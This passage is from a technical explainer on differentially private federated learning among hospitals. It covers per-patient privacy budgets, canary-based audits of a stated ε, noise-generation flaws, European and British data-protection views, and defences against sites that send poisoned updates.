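Hospitals can then test on public or simulated data whether the model would be useful at that ε. If it wouldn't be, they can use fewer features, recruit more sites or hide each site's update. Raising ε until the model works would mean that patients bear however much risk a useful model requires.

### Who sets the budget and keeps the ledger?

Each hospital should set the limit on privacy loss for its own patients, because it is responsible for their records and knows which projects have used them. A project's server has information only about that project. In the Canadian design, a committee at each hospital already approves every request for data, so it could also keep a record of privacy losses.

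Suppose a hospital limits each patient's total μ to 0.5, the upper end of the range that Dong and colleagues consider reasonably private. The squares of μ add up across projects, so their sum can be at most 0.25. A project like the one in the five-hospital example uses 0.072 of that. The hospital can approve three, which together give ε = 1.8, but a fourth would exceed the limit. The hospital also has to count failed runs and tuning toward the total.

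Monitoring can use more of the privacy budget than training. *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* recommends that sites regularly report accuracy, calibration and signs that their data have changed. In the earlier example, one accuracy report on 500 patients, with noise of two percentage points, added 0.01 to the squared privacy loss. Twelve monthly reports on the same patients would add 0.12, more than the whole training run.

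The ledger covers only noisy releases. NIST warns that differential privacy does nothing to reduce the risk from exact statistics that a hospital also publishes about the same patients, such as record counts in a data catalogue.

### Auditing a stated ε

An audit tests whether an attacker can detect a known record more often than the stated ε allows. The auditor creates an easily detected record, called a canary, such as a patient with a diagnosis that nobody else has. The auditor then trains many models with the canary and many with an ordinary record in its place, and tries to tell from the updates which runs contained the canary.

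Let t be the share of runs with the canary that the auditor flags, and f the share of runs without it that the auditor flags by mistake. Differential privacy requires t ≤ e^ε f + δ, so

ε ≥ ln((t − δ)/f).

Suppose the auditor flags 500 of 1,000 runs with the canary (t = 0.50) and 50 of 1,000 runs without it (f = 0.05). Ignoring the tiny δ, the estimate of ε is ln(0.50/0.05) = 2.3. To allow for chance, the auditor replaces t with its lower confidence limit, 0.469, and f with its upper limit, 0.065. This gives a lower bound on ε of about 1.97, with 95% confidence. If the hospitals had stated ε = 1, their software or their analysis must contain an error.

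Tramèr and colleagues used this approach to find the error in the digit-recognition code described earlier, but they needed 200,000 trained models. Audits can also show that a guarantee protects the wrong unit, such as a single record instead of a patient. Knolle and colleagues showed this with attacks on the data of patients who had several records.

Passing an audit proves much less than failing one. With the correct noise for the five hospitals, even the best attack flags only 8.4% of runs with the canary at a false alarm rate of 5%. With 1,000 runs of each kind, the lower bound on ε would be close to zero. To demonstrate the full ε of 1 with this formula, the auditor would have to rely on outputs that occur in only about 6 of every 100,000 runs without the canary. A weak attack also gives a low bound, even if the software is badly flawed.

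Newer audits need far fewer runs. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023), Nasr, Hayes and colleagues obtained nearly exact estimates from two training runs by using every update and the known mathematical form of the privacy loss. This suits federated learning because the server already sees every update. For the five hospitals, an auditor who could assume normally distributed noise would get a lower bound of about 0.7 from the same 2,000 runs.

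Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski showed in 2023 that a single training run can be enough to audit a privacy guarantee. The auditor flips a coin for each of many test examples, called canaries, to decide whether to include it in the training data, and after training guesses which ones were included. If training satisfies differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0, the auditor can expect to guess at most 73% correctly. If 90 of 100 guesses are correct, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that ε is at least about 1.6, still assuming δ = 0.

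Logistic regression also allows a simpler check before training starts. A hospital can fix the coefficients, compute its update 10,000 times on simulated records and measure the spread of each coordinate, which should be 0.0264. It can then switch off the noise and replace one record with an extreme one, such as a patient aged one million. If clipping works, the average moves by no more than 0.001. The first test would catch a wrong noise level, and the second would catch gradients being averaged before they are clipped.

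### Faults in the noise itself

Privacy can also fail when the amount of noise is right but the software generates it unsafely. NIST lists random-number generators, floating-point arithmetic and running time among the possible causes of privacy failures, along with incorrect proofs.

Researchers often start their random-number generator from a fixed seed so that others can reproduce their results. If a hospital does this, anyone who knows the code and the seed can recreate the noise and subtract it. If all five hospitals run the same software with the same seed, they also add the same 21 numbers in each round. The noise then stays at 0.0264 instead of averaging down to 0.0118, and the server can cancel it by subtracting one hospital's update from another's. Each hospital should therefore use a cryptographically secure generator with its own secret seed.

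Floating-point arithmetic causes a less obvious failure. A computer can represent only some real numbers, and the usual method of drawing Laplace noise can produce only some of those. As a result, some noisy outputs are possible when the true value is 10 but impossible when it is 11. An attacker who sees one of them can rule out 11, whatever the stated ε. Mironov (2012) found that all four general-purpose differential privacy systems then available to the public were vulnerable, and proposed a fix. Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021) showed in *Are We There Yet?* that Gaussian noise has a similar weakness.

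Jin and colleagues also studied timing attacks. If a program takes longer to draw some noise values than others, an observer who measures the delay learns something about the noise. A hospital can reduce this risk by sending its update at a fixed time in each round. Whole-number noise, described earlier for secure aggregation, avoids the floating-point problem, but the time taken to draw it can still reveal something about its value.

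### Are updates and models personal data?

Under European data protection law, an update can still count as personal data even if the records stayed at the hospital. Whether it is anonymous depends on the case, according to the European Union's 2025 paper on federated learning, written by staff of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) and the Spanish data protection agency. The organisation responsible for the data must assess whether anyone could extract information about a person from the updates or the finished model. The paper describes reconstruction as difficult and often impossible, but recommends that organisations assess the risk before they build the system. It is a technical description and does not state official EDPS policy.

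Noise can support the argument that extraction is unlikely, because it limits what any attacker can learn from the protected output. The paper lists noise as one possible safeguard, along with encryption, secure aggregation and trusted execution environments, and adds that no such technology is a "silver bullet". The paper does not give a value of ε below which an update or a model becomes anonymous.

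Noise also leaves the hospital's other duties unchanged. Training on patients' records still counts as processing personal data, so the hospital needs a legal basis, must inform patients and must keep the records secure. Noise in the updates does not protect the records if someone steals the database.

The British Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), which presents a regulator's view, similarly suggests combining federated learning with differential privacy to protect the output. It tells organisations to consider attackers who see gradients, observe the model over time or manipulate it.

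### Sites that send false updates

Differential privacy limits what others can learn from a site, but it doesn't ensure that the site trains on real data or sends an unaltered update. The EDPS paper distinguishes data poisoning, where someone adds false records to a site's training data, from model poisoning, where someone alters the update itself.

The server can reject updates that are too long. In the five-hospital example, an honest average gradient has a length of at most 1, and the noise has a typical length of 0.12. But a dishonest hospital could still send an update of length 1 that affects only one coefficient. This would move that coordinate of the average by 0.2, about 13 times the starting gradient of a typical medical feature. Clipping each patient's gradient doesn't prevent this, because the hospital controls the clipping. A hospital could also get more weight in the average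 by overstating its number of records.

The EDPS paper suggests looking for statistically unusual updates. This can catch crude attacks, but it may also flag an honest children's hospital and miss a site that reverses some of its patients' outcomes. Secure aggregation makes the search harder because it hides individual updates from the server. The paper also mentions asking sites for statistics about their data, but those statistics would need added noise and would use part of the privacy budget.

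Another defence is to replace the average with the median of the five values for each coefficient. One dishonest hospital then can't push the result outside the range of the honest hospitals' values. If the hospitals have similar patients, the noise rises only from 0.0118 to 0.0141. But the median can exclude the values of an honest hospital whose patients really are unusual.

In the networks that Kuo and colleagues studied, contracts set penalties for breaking the rules. The contracts give the other institutions legal recourse if they can show that a site cheated, but don't block an attack.
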